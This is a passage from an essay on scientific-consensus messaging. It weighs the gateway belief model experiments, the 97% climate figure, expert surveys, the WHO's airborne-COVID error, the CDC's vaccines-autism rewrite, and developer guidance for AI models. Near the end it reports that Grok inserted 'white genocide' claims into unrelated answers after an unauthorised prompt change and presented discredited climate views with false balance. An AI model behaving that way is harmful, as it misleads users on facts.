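Kahan also criticizes the 2015 experiment behind the gateway belief model. In his 2017 reanalysis, he first compared the answers the message and control groups gave afterwards. The groups differed by 1.3 to 2.6 points out of 100 on the two beliefs, on worry and on support for action, and none of these differences was significant.

Van der Linden and colleagues replied that the better test is to compare how much each group's answers changed. Kahan's paper includes that test too:

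| Measure (0–100) | Extra rise among people who saw the message | *z* | Kahan's odds in favour of no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 2.5 | 1.39 | 12.5 to 1 |
| It is human-caused | 3.9 | 2.59 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Worry | 2.8 | 2.22 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Support for action | 2.1 | 1.60 | 9.1 to 1 |

The *z* value is the difference divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Kahan's own figures therefore support the reply's claim that the message affected worry and belief in human causation, though he dismisses those effects as "exceedingly small".

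The non-significant results for the other two measures are only weak evidence that the message had no effect on them. The standard error for support was 1.32 points, so the data fit anything from a fall of half a point to a rise of almost five. If the true effect was the 0.09 standard deviations that the researchers found in 2019, an experiment with only 115 people in the control group had about a 15% chance of detecting it. Van der Linden and colleagues add that 40% of people who saw the message increased their support by more than the median change, compared with 21% of the control group, a highly significant difference. The two results are compatible if support rose a little for many people while a few large changes made the averages noisy.

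The last column of the table contains Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Kahan approximated the odds in favour of no effect by multiplying the square root of the sample size by e^(−*z*²/2). For support, √1,104 is about 33, e^(−1.28) is about 0.28, and the product is about 9. If the groups had been identical, the odds would have been 33 to 1 in favour of no effect, and they favour an effect only when *z* exceeds about 2.65. The result for human causation can therefore be statistically significant and still slightly favour no effect. Van der Linden and colleagues reject Bayes factors as a way to weigh evidence, although they also report one in their reply, of 360,000 to 1, for the message's effect on perceived consensus.

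The published statistical model has only one arrow from the message, to perceived consensus. Kahan calls this misspecified, because the later arrows, to beliefs, worry and support, would look the same if the message had changed only people's estimates of the consensus. If some people in both groups gave higher answers to every question the second time, changes in estimated consensus would correlate with changes in belief. The model would multiply that correlation by the message's 12.8-point effect on estimates, producing an indirect effect on belief even if the message had not changed belief.

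Van der Linden and colleagues answer that they included the missing arrows at first, but removed them to keep the model simple because they were no longer significant after accounting for perceived consensus. They also deny that a message must have a detectable total effect before researchers can look for an indirect one, and most modern statisticians agree. But their answer doesn't fix the problem Kahan identified, because with so few people in the control group, an arrow can be non-significant and still matter, and nobody randomly assigned people's estimates of the consensus.

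The question about human causation began "Assuming climate change IS happening". Between 20% and 25% of Americans at the time doubted that the planet was warming, and their answers to a hypothetical question can't show whether the message changed their minds. Van der Linden and colleagues don't address this in their reply.

Kahan also broke the results down by party. Compared with the control group, the message raised Democrats' estimates of the consensus by about 6 points and Republicans' by about 28. It raised worry by about 5 points among Democrats and 1 among Republicans, and belief in human causation by about 6 points among Democrats and 3 among Republicans. The party differences in worry and belief weren't significant, and the control group contained few Republicans, so these figures are rough. Still, Republicans' estimates of the consensus rose far more than Democrats' did, while their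 own views didn't clearly change any more, which fits Kahan's theory. The 28-point rise fits it less well, because a single sentence shouldn't move Republicans' estimates that far if those estimates simply express party loyalty.

The much larger 2019 replication, which van der Linden and colleagues had posted in an early form in 2016, settled part of the dispute because its effects, though small, were all statistically significant. Kahan objected that a huge sample can make a trivial effect significant. This is a fair reason to question whether the effects are important, but not whether they exist, since a large sample also measures small effects more accurately. The two sides still disagree about whether such small changes matter, and whether they happen because people revise their estimates of the consensus. Van der Linden and colleagues also call the choice between the two theories a false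 dilemma, since people can learn from a consensus message and protect their group identity at the same time. Later experiments on polarisation and reactance test how often identity protection outweighs learning.

### Separating the facts from the side

Kahan advises communicators to protect people from having to choose between knowing what scientists know and "being who they are". He calls this the disentanglement principle.

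Kahan's main real-world example is southeast Florida, where residents are as divided over human-caused warming as other Americans. Four counties there still adopted a joint climate plan with 110 measures, with support from Republican and Democratic officials. The public meetings dealt with flooding, drinking water and building codes, and didn't ask anyone what was causing the warming. The example shows that people can use climate science together while disagreeing about its politics. But there was no comparison region, and Florida had unusually strong reasons to act because seawater was already threatening its freshwater supply, so the style of communication may not have made the difference. Kahan also belonged to a research team that advised the counties.

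An assistant could easily follow this advice. If a user asked whether humans are causing climate change, it could say that climate scientists have concluded that they are, explain how the scientists ruled out the sun and other natural causes, and then stop. It wouldn't call people who disagree deniers, mention which party they vote for, or ask the user to agree. If someone asked whether to buy a house near Miami Beach, it would give them flood projections and insurance costs without lecturing them on the consensus.

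The first of those answers is still a consensus message, because "Climate scientists have concluded" reports agreement among experts. Kahan used a similar phrase in his quiz, so he and van der Linden could both accept it. They would disagree about adding "97%", which van der Linden considers the useful part and Kahan thinks partisans have spoiled. They would also judge the answer differently. In Kahan's survey, the people who knew most about climate science were the most divided over whether humans are causing climate change, so an assistant that followed his advice perfectly might leave a user better informed but no more convinced.

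## The objection that no one has clear authority to declare a consensus

Kahan worries about how listeners take a consensus message, while other critics worry about who gets to issue one. Science has no office that declares a consensus, so anyone who announces one must first choose a claim, decide whose opinion counts and settle how much dissent to disregard. People can argue with a campaign about those choices, but someone who reads "scientists agree" in an assistant's answer can't tell that anyone made them.

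### The critics and John Cook

In *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017), Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues make this objection at length, although they accept that humans are warming the planet. They criticize the 97% figure, which the cognitive scientist John Cook and eight co-authors published in 2013 after classifying the abstracts of thousands of papers.

Pearce and colleagues think the count stirred up the doubt that Cook's team hoped to end. Critics attacked the judgements behind it on blogs and in journals, and the argument reached Congress. Pearce and colleagues consider this predictable, because each side has a motive to criticize the other's methods when a lot depends on a finding, and technical judgements are always open to criticism.

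They also think that "humans cause global warming" is too modest a claim to help much with policy, while scientists disagree about many things that policymakers want to know. In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave no best estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet, because different lines of evidence gave different values. It gave a best estimate of 3°C in 2021, so disagreements of this kind can narrow within a few years. People also easily stretch a modest claim. When President Obama tweeted the 97% figure, he added that climate change was "dangerous", which Cook's team had not assessed.

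Governments also don't wait for scientists to agree before making policy. Before the Montreal negotiations on ozone-destroying chemicals, observers expected a weak treaty despite claims of a scientific consensus. Pearce and colleagues credit the eventual agreement to the unexpected discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and to changes in position by big chemical companies and the European Community. They also point to Rick Perry, who rejected the climate consensus but, as governor, helped make Texas the leading American producer of wind power.

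The philosopher Kristen Intemann makes the related argument in *Who Needs Consensus Anyway?* (2017) that people who answer manufactured doubt by declaring a consensus risk accepting the doubters' premise that governments shouldn't act until scientists agree. That premise is wrong, since a town can sensibly build flood defences even when hydrologists disagree about whether the next big flood will come in ten years or fifty.

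Cook replied to Pearce and colleagues in a journal and, with van der Linden and two other proponents of the gateway belief model, summarised the reply for a wider audience in *Why the 97% climate consensus is important*. They call the choice between stating the consensus and discussing policy a false one, because agreeing that a problem exists helps people discuss what to do about it. Opponents of climate policy have spent decades telling the public that scientists disagree, and Cook and colleagues consider it unethical to withhold the correction.

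Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) use polls in *A Reply to Cook and Oreskes on Climate Science Consensus Messaging* to argue that the public doesn't need to know the consensus figure. In 2017, 70% of Americans thought global warming was happening and 69% of registered voters wanted to take part in the Paris climate agreement, although few Americans knew how strong the scientific consensus was. This shows that a majority can form when few people know the figure, but not that the figure would make no difference to the 42% who didn't say that warming is mostly human-caused.

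The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, because Pearce and colleagues agree that the consensus is sometimes worth stating. Much of their complaint is that stating it crowds out other topics. That applies better to campaigns, which have limited airtime, than to assistants, which can explain what causes warming and discuss carbon taxes, whether with the same user or different ones. Their complaint about the judgements behind the number applies fully to an assistant, since it would repeat the number to far more people.

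### Where the 97% comes from

Cook's team searched a database for papers from 1991 to 2011 on "global climate change" or "global warming". Volunteers read 11,944 abstracts and rated each one's position on whether humans are causing warming.

| Position of the abstract | Number | Share of all abstracts | Share of those taking a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses human-caused warming | 3,896 | 32.6% | 97.1% |
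| Rejects it | 78 | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Uncertain about the cause | 40 | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Takes no position | 7,930 | 66.4% | |

Cook's team counted the 40 uncertain abstracts among the 4,014 that take a position, and the 3,896 that endorse human-caused warming are 97.1% of those. Two thirds of all the abstracts don't mention the cause, so it would be false to say that 97% of climate papers endorse human-caused warming. Counting every abstract that doesn't reject the idea as accepting it would give 99.3%. The geologist James Powell has used a method like this, and *Does it matter if the consensus on anthropogenic global warming is 97%* (Skuce 2017) defends the lower figure against it. The same abstracts can therefore yield 33%, 97% or 99%, depending on how one counts those that don't state a position.

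The argument for leaving out abstracts that take no position is that most researchers have no reason to restate what their field takes for granted. A biologist describing how warm water affects coral doesn't need to use part of a 200-word abstract to explain why the water is warm. Cook's team tested this by asking authors to rate their own papers. Volunteers had rated 1,339 of 2,142 abstracts as neutral or undecided, but the authors put only 761 of the full papers in that category. Of the papers that their authors said took a position, 97.2% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. Only 14% of the authors replied, and the more motivated ones may have been more likely to, but their answers are hard to reconcile with a large hidden opposition.

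An older study gives more support to counting only the papers that take a position. In 2004 the historian Naomi Oreskes judged that 75% of a sample of papers endorsed the consensus, because she counted papers on the effects of warming, or on reducing it, as implicit endorsements. Cook's team rated 894 papers from her sample by their own rules and got 28%. Pearce and colleagues cite this 47-point gap as evidence of how much the counts depend on judgement. But neither Oreskes nor Cook's team found any paper that rejected the consensus, so the share of endorsements among papers taking a position was 100% under both sets of rules.

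For total agreement to fall to 90%, about 1,076 of the 7,930 abstracts that took no position would have to come from papers that reject or doubt human-caused warming. That is 13.6% of them, compared with 2.9% of the abstracts that took a position. It would be odd for dissent to be nearly five times as common among papers whose abstracts don't mention it, since researchers have reason to report a surprising result. The economist Richard Tol, a persistent critic of the study, argued for a slightly lower level of agreement. In *Reply to 'Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming'*, Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues attribute his figure to a calculation error. Tol still agreed that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming.

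The weaker point is what the abstracts endorsed. Only 64 stated that humans have caused most of the warming. Another 922 explicitly endorsed human-caused warming without saying how much humans contributed, and the other 2,910 only implied it. In *John Cook's Response to My Criticism*, Friedman objects to a later sentence by Cook that described the 97% as agreeing that human emissions are the *main* cause. Cook accuses him of quoting it out of context, but even in full the sentence makes a stronger claim than most of the abstracts did. On Skeptical Science, the website Cook founded, his team explain that they deliberately included studies that didn't put a number on the human share, while using as one of their definitions the IPCC's 2007 position that most of the recent warming is very likely human-caused.

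In this part of Cook's study, 97% of the abstracts that took a position stated or implied that humans are causing global warming. The sentence in the gateway experiments, "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening", is about scientists. Defending it requires a survey of scientists, which this part of the study did not include.

### Asking experts and convening them

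Surveys ask scientists directly, but someone has to decide which scientists count. Of the more than 3,000 earth scientists who responded to a survey published in 2009 by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 82% said human activity is a significant contributing factor in changing global temperatures. The share was 97% (75 of 77) among climatologists who published mainly on climate change, and 47% among economic geologists, who study deposits such as oil and metal ores. With a sample of 77, the margin of error runs from about 91% to 99%, so the match with Cook's figure to the nearest percentage point is partly luck.

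Cook and his co-authors compare several such groups in the *Consensus Handbook* (2018) and find that agreement rises with expertise in climate science. They warn against "fake experts", people with impressive credentials in the wrong subject. Governments as well as campaigners can make the mistake of relying on such people. In May 2020 Israel's National Security Council set up a panel to advise on ending coronavirus restrictions and filled it mostly with physicists who had never worked on health.

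Limiting the group to specialists also has a drawback, because people who doubt a field's premises tend not to join it. Nearly all homeopaths, for example, believe in homeopathy. Agreement among specialists is strong evidence only if they would have noticed their field's mistakes, and no survey of them can establish that.

Surveys are also slow, and many experts ignore them. The philosopher Peter Vickers and colleagues tried to address both problems in a 2024 paper, *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion and extent of agreement*. They had a coordinator at each of 30 institutions in 12 countries write to the scientists there, rather than emailing strangers. The survey took about ten seconds and had a single statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, with five possible answers from strong agreement to strong disagreement.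 Of 20,085 scientists invited in June 2023, 6,807 answered.

That is a 34% response rate, which is good for an unsolicited survey of this size, and the team could repeat the survey whenever opinion might have shifted. But if 95% of those who replied agreed with a statement, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 32% to 98%. The low end is implausible for a question about whether a virus causes COVID-19, but on a subject where dissent could damage a career, the people who don't answer might well differ from those who do. A network like this would help an assistant mainly on newer questions, where it currently has no count to cite.

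Vickers has also proposed a threshold. He calls a claim "future-proof", meaning that scientists won't have to revise it, if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community accept it, as they do the claim that the Earth has an iron core. Miller (2024), in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, reports Vickers's condition that scientists mustn't aim for the threshold, because a community trying to reach 95% could get there by silencing dissenters.

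Assessment bodies review the evidence rather than calculate a percentage of agreement. The US National Academies, for instance, convened 20 scientists to examine genetically engineered crops. As Landrum and Slater describe it, the panel reviewed hundreds of studies and took evidence at public meetings, and other experts then checked its report. The panel found no substantiated evidence that these crops carry different health risks from conventional ones. Unlike a percentage, a report like this can define the claim carefully and describe how strong the evidence is. Landrum and Slater quote Cook himself as saying that our understanding of climate change doesn't rest on "a show of hands".

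But a panel's report may not match what its members think. In a 1956 National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of radiation, leading geneticists presented a united front even though they disagreed about what doses were safe. According to the historian and philosopher John Beatty, they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they didn't think the public could handle uncertainty. A survey of the same geneticists might have exposed the disagreement.

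Expert panels can also agree sincerely but too soon. In early 2020 the experts advising the British government agreed that lockdowns would be ineffective and impractical. The government accepted this view, and in 2021 two parliamentary committees blamed the delay in locking down partly on "groupthink".

Sometimes a supposed consensus comes from a letter rather than a panel. In February 2020, 27 scientists signed a statement in *The Lancet* condemning suggestions that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin, and many readers took it to represent the view of scientists in general. An essay in *The New Atlantis* argues that experts mischaracterised what was known about the virus's origin and that this damaged trust in expertise. Whatever that origin turns out to be, the statement is evidence only of what its signatories were willing to endorse.

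### When agreement is a sign of knowledge

If sincere experts can agree on something false, an outsider needs a way to tell which agreements to rely on. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), suggests asking what best explains the agreement. The experts might know something, but they might also share a bias, want to present a united front or have been lucky. He thinks knowledge is the best explanation when three conditions hold, each of which is a matter of degree.

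- **Social calibration.** The experts mean the same things by their terms and share basic standards of evidence, so that they are really agreeing on one claim.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several different kinds of evidence seem to support the claim, and the experts aren't ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, employer, funding and outlook, so no single interest or prejudice could easily account for their agreement.

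Miller uses an invented case to show that the third is more than a means to the second. Epidemiologists and chemists, using quite different methods, all find that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer. You then learn that tobacco companies helped pay for every study. The evidence looks as varied as before, but you now have another explanation for why the findings agree.

For about 30 years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A bacterium caused most of the ulcers they blamed on acid. Barry Marshall, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery, infected himself with the bacterium in 1984 to support this explanation. Miller uses the case to show that unrelated biases can favor the same conclusion, and it is also a good test of his conditions.

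The ulcer consensus met the calibration criterion, since doctors on both sides knew what an ulcer was and what it would mean for bacteria to cause one. It also seemed to do fairly well on consilience, because an influential 1954 study seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. But supporters of the bacterial theory kept challenging the consensus, and their colleagues paid little attention, partly because these supporters had less status. The consensus did worst on diversity. Drug companies had patents until 1994 on antacids that patients took for years, so they had little reason to fund research into a cure that takes one course of antibiotics.

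Miller's conditions would have justified some doubt in 1975, but this is easier to see now. Companies also profit from insulin, and doctors are right about it. Every field has low-status dissenters, and most of them are wrong. Someone applying the conditions at the time could reasonably have become less sure that acid caused ulcers, without having any reason to think that bacteria did.

The conditions are still useful because they let people argue about something other than whether they trust scientists. The trusting and wary listeners in the case for the gateway belief model disagreed about how often experts would agree on something false. The wary listener's 45% is hard to defend if the experts work in rival countries for different employers and use different methods, while the trusting listener's 5% is hard to defend if one industry paid for all the studies.

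Miller doesn't require unanimity for a consensus, since even a well-supported claim is unlikely to get it. If each of 100 experts independently has a 95% chance of accepting such a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is about 0.6%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. We should therefore expect a few dissenters, and if there are none, someone may be silencing them.

Deciding which dissenters an outsider can safely disregard is harder. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner would disregard dissent if wrongly rejecting the accepted claim would do serious harm, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall on different people. Research that denied the harms of smoking meets all four conditions. Oreskes puts more weight on bad faith and conflicts of interest,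 but Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Intemann reply that nobody can know a scientist's motives. An assistant can't either, so it does better to describe where a dissenting study went wrong than to guess why someone wrote it.

### The World Health Organization and airborne COVID-19

On 28 March 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) posted "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne" on social media. It said the virus spreads mainly in droplets that are too heavy to hang in the air. The distinction mattered because people can avoid heavy droplets by keeping their distance, but they need ventilation and better masks to protect themselves from a virus that lingers in the air.

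By then a choir in Washington state had held the rehearsal that became the best-known evidence against this. One of the 61 people who attended on 10 March had symptoms, and 53 became ill with confirmed or probable COVID-19. In July, 239 scientists backed an open letter by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton urging health authorities to recognise airborne spread. The WHO conceded within days that it couldn't rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but its main public explanation of how the virus spreads did not use the word "airborne" until December 2021. Its chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, later said the WHO should have acted much earlier.

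The dispute was partly about the word "airborne". In hospital infection control, it traditionally meant that a disease travels long distances on tiny particles, as measles does. Physicists who study aerosols used it for anything people inhale from the air, including at close range. Miller's first condition was therefore not met, because two expert communities were using one term for different things. A statement that sounded like settled fact to the public was, at best, true only in the hospital sense. The third condition was also poorly met, because specialists in infection control dominated the WHO's advice and aerosol scientists had to press their case from outside.

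If someone had asked an AI assistant in April 2020 whether COVID-19 was airborne, the assistant could truthfully have said that the WHO denied it. It could not truthfully have said that experts agreed with the WHO, because nobody had established that they did and many aerosol scientists disagreed. If it had answered "no", it would have been wrong and would have shown far more confidence than the evidence allowed.

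### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

The WHO was slow to catch up with the evidence, but the CDC moved away from it when it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, which until then had stated that there is no link. The agency's reason, quoted in Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation*, was that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". According to CIDRAP's *Words matter*, the CDC made the change at the behest of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime opponent of vaccines.

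The agency had switched to a standard of proof that no number of studies could meet. No new study had overturned the old statement, and the specialists hadn't changed their minds. On the rewritten page, the agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk, and explained in a note that the heading remained because of a political agreement with the chairman of the Senate health committee.

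The new position was still on the site at the end of April 2026, after the protests and before the latest known revision in July.

In *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), published in *Science*, Robert Böhm and colleagues tested how the rewrite affects readers. They divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the old statement, the new one or neither. Participants then rated their views on seven-point scales. Those who read the new statement saw vaccines as riskier and were less willing to get recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less and engaged in more conspiracy-based reasoning. The effects were similar across political views.

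CIDRAP's report and the paper's abstract give the direction of these effects but not their size. If the groups were about equal in number, a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations would have been statistically significant, so the significant effects could still be small. The researchers also measured intentions, according to a press release from BNITM, a tropical medicine institute in Hamburg, and people don't always do what they tell a survey they will.

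The new statement stresses uncertainty, but it also accuses health authorities of having ignored studies that support a link. Readers might have lost trust because of the accusation, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence of how people react to scientific uncertainty. For consensus messages, the most relevant comparison is between people who read the old statement and people who read nothing, and neither CIDRAP nor the abstract mentions a benefit from reading the old statement. The experiment does provide evidence that an official body can do harm by casting doubt on a well-supported claim.

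The effects were similar across parties, which is a problem for Kahan. If people credit experts according to their group's values, as he argues, Republicans should have been more willing than Democrats to believe a statement from Kennedy's CDC. The result suggests that many people still read the agency's website as information about vaccines. But ruling out a modest difference would require large subgroups, and few people's views on vaccines are as tied to party as their views on climate.

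### Three things to report

An assistant that treated official statements as the consensus would have been too confident in 2020 that COVID-19 wasn't airborne. In 2025, after the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism, the same assistant wouldn't have been confident enough that vaccines don't cause autism. Telling it to distrust agencies wouldn't help, because on most health questions an official page is the best short summary available. One autism researcher who responded to the CDC's rewrite in The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, still considered most of the agency's other information on autism accurate and helpful.

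It would help to distinguish between official positions, expert agreement and evidence, since any of them can change without the others. It is true that the CDC says a link between vaccines and autism hasn't been ruled out, and an assistant should report this to someone who asks what the CDC says. But it doesn't answer the question of what experts think, let alone whether vaccines cause autism. How far developers' rules let an assistant depart from an official body's position is a separate matter.

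The critics are right that no one has the authority to declare a consensus, but people can still find out whether one exists. On human-caused warming, researchers have counted papers, surveyed specialists and convened panels, and these methods have different weaknesses but give the same answer. An assistant can report that agreement and, if asked, say who counted and what they counted. In April 2020, it would have had no comparable evidence of agreement on whether COVID-19 was airborne, and should have attributed the WHO's position to the WHO.

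## What developers and governments tell assistants to do

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, publish long documents on how their models should behave. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published some of the instructions it gives its chatbot Grok, and since 2025 the US government has set conditions for the language models its agencies buy. These are all relevant to whether an assistant should tell people what scientists agree on, but they support different answers and leave the hardest judgements to the model.

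### OpenAI: the best-supported view or the most accepted one

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has different rules for facts and values. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and competing views without taking a stance. An assistant following these rules would say plainly that vaccines don't cause autism, but would set out the arguments on both sides if asked whether governments should require vaccination. The distinction helps keep assistants from presenting agreement about a fact as agreement about a policy.

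On topics with several perspectives, the assistant should also divide its attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". These usually match because scientists tend to accept what the evidence supports, but they can differ while scientists in a field are changing their minds.

Suppose an assistant in the late 1980s were asked what causes stomach ulcers, when nine in ten specialists (say) still blamed acid but a fair reading of the studies favoured a bacterium by 70 to 30. A 300-word answer divided by acceptance would give acid 270 words and the bacterium 30. Divided by evidence, it would give acid 90 and the bacterium 210. The assistant would lead with the bacterium under the rule about the strongest scientific support, but would spend most of the answer on acid under "level of acceptance". OpenAI joins the two standards with "and" and doesn't explain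 how to combine them. The most useful answer would probably say that most specialists blame acid but the newer studies point to a bacterium.

It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. An assistant that went by public opinion would give a good share of its answer to the claim that vaccines cause autism, since most American adults are unsure about it, while one that went only by specialist opinion would give it almost none. OpenAI asks for particular attention to views "supported by reliable sources", which favours the specialists.

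OpenAI tells the assistant to answer plainly, without "false neutrality" or too many qualifications, when there is no valid opposing perspective. The assistant can say that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't "try to persuade the user". The rule against persuasion is somewhat at odds with consensus messaging, which researchers judge by whether it changes people's beliefs.

The rule on honesty removes most of the difficulty. OpenAI considers it lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Someone who thinks a third of climate scientists reject human-caused warming is missing such information, so the assistant has a reason to mention the consensus even if it isn't trying to change her mind about anything else. It would break the rule against persuasion if it kept repeating "97%" until she gave in. It would also be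 steering her if it mentioned expert agreement only when the experts supported a conclusion it favoured.

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How sure an assistant should be before it drops its hedges also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the one before. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 points. A confident answer then scores better on average than a hedged one whenever the assistant is more than 50% likely to be right. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead of −2, the threshold rises to about 83%. OpenAI asks for more caution when the stakes are high, which amounts to increasing the penalty for a confident wrong answer.

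OpenAI also makes its own claim about what scientists agree on. It tells the assistant not to make confident claims about whether the assistant is conscious, and to describe AI consciousness as a matter of debate. OpenAI says it believes this default reflects "the current scientific consensus", and adds that the default is safer for users and easy for researchers to remove. The claim about scientists may well be true, but OpenAI cites no survey or assessment for it, and has an obvious interest in what its product says about itself. Pearce and colleagues' complaint about unseen judgements applies here, although readers of the document can at least find the claim and dispute it.

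Users and developers can override the default of objectivity by asking explicitly. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer instructs the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the end user may not know about the instruction. A company could therefore probably use OpenAI's models to build a product that argues against mainstream climate science, within OpenAI's limits on deception. Users have more protection in ChatGPT itself, where OpenAI says that other companies' customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that undermine people's ability to form informed opinions.

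### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI revised the document in December 2025, August 2026 and October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe the December changes as mostly about teenagers. The August revision clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises, which matters for consensus because people often include claims about experts in their questions. Someone who asks "Since doctors are split on whether vaccines cause autism, which side has the better studies?" needs to hear that doctors aren't split before the assistant discusses the studies.

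The October revision was much larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces five values around which the company reorganised its guidance. They include honesty and "human agency", meaning people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults. People can ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what they would like to hear.

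This limits how far an assistant could follow Kahan's advice. The October revision also has new guidance on using past conversations and memories, so a model may have good evidence that a user is a conservative who dislikes environmental regulation. The model could reasonably avoid insulting politicians she supports, as it should for everyone, but it shouldn't give her a weaker account of what climate scientists think.

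In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The flat Earth example, which OpenAI used in 2025 to illustrate factual questions, has the same weakness as a guide to consensus, because no one needs a rule to answer it correctly. An example from an ongoing scientific dispute would be more helpful.

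Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes OpenAI's announcements, lists no further revision up to 24 November 2026. OpenAI has said of both the 2025 and 2026 versions that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. The rules therefore describe what OpenAI wants its assistants to do, and what they say about expert opinion must be measured separately.

### Anthropic: calibration before official positions

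Anthropic calls its document a constitution and published the current version in January 2026. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic uses the document in training and that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though Claude's answers might not always live up to it.

The constitution asks Claude to be calibrated, matching its confidence in a claim to the evidence even where this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Under this rule, Claude would not have had to repeat the World Health Organization's mistake about airborne COVID-19, and it does not have to follow the CDC's rewrite on vaccines and autism.

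Permission to depart from official bodies makes an assistant more accurate only if its judgement is good enough. Suppose official bodies are right on 95 of 100 questions. An assistant that always repeats them is wrong five times. Another assistant departs from them when it thinks the evidence warrants it. If it catches three of the five mistakes but wrongly rejects five of the 95 correct answers, it is wrong seven times. To do better than simple deference while catching three mistakes, it could wrongly reject at most two correct answers. That standard is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as official bodies become more accurate. But an assistant can often stay calibrated without contradicting an official claim, by saying that the claim is less certain than it sounds.

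Under the constitution, Claude should also represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so it has to decide whether a consensus exists. It can't simply look up the official position, because the rule on calibration allows for that position being wrong. The rule on perspectives also doesn't specify how much agreement counts as a consensus, and definitions vary. If a good survey found that 80% of specialists agreed on a claim, Claude could present one view by the average person's threshold of 62%, but should present several by Vickers's threshold of 95%.

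In most conversations, Claude will have no survey to rely on and will have to estimate expert opinion from what it read in training or finds on the web, where a few dissenters may have written far more than the many specialists who saw nothing to argue about. So the rule makes an AI model one of the judges of when scientists agree, a role the critics were already reluctant to give to campaigners and government agencies.

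Anthropic warns in Claude's constitution that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The worry is partly about correlated mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patients ask different doctors the same question, and each doctor has a one in ten chance of being wrong. About 100 patients hear something false, and the others can tell them so. If all 1,000 instead ask the same assistant, and it is wrong on one question in ten, they all hear the right answer to most questions and a wrong answer to the rest. The average error rate is the same, but the assistant's mistakes are harder to discover because nobody has heard a different answer.

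This warning is a reason for Claude to be careful with consensus statements, but hardly a reason to avoid them. It is about Claude's own views, while "nearly all specialists who have studied this think so" reports the specialists' view, which the user can check. Naming the survey or assessment Claude relied on makes that even easier.

### xAI: scepticism of mainstream authority

xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. A system prompt is text that a model reads before the user's first message, so a company can change it overnight without retraining anything. xAI published its prompts after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, which the company blamed on an unauthorised modification.

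In the published text, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". In July 2025, the company added an instruction for a later model to look for "diverse sources representing all parties" on current events, subjective claims and statistics.

An assistant told to be sceptical can still report a consensus. A sceptic who checked the papers, surveys and assessments on climate change would find that they agree, without deferring blindly to anyone. Looking for sources from all parties is riskier when the subject is a scientific fact, because it can create false balance.

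In 2025, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, was trying out chatbots on climate questions when he noticed that Grok had begun to present discredited views alongside mainstream climate science. Reporters who asked about the change were told that xAI had adjusted Grok to be politically neutral after complaints that earlier versions leaned progressive.

That explanation is plausible, since Musk had said publicly in 2023 that xAI would move Grok closer to political neutrality. It also shows the problem with applying political neutrality to a factual question, which is that the midpoint between two parties moves away from the experts as one party does. Kahan found liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans far apart on the cause of warming. An assistant aiming for the midpoint between them would treat the question as roughly even, though climate scientists don't.

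Dessler's finding is one expert's observation of one product, and it doesn't include how often Grok made the mistake. Outsiders also can't tell how much the system prompt contributed, because xAI published the prompt but not the training data or the feedback that shaped the model's answers. Still, a widely used assistant showed false balance in a field where the consensus is better documented than in almost any other.

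### The US government: truth-seeking and neutrality

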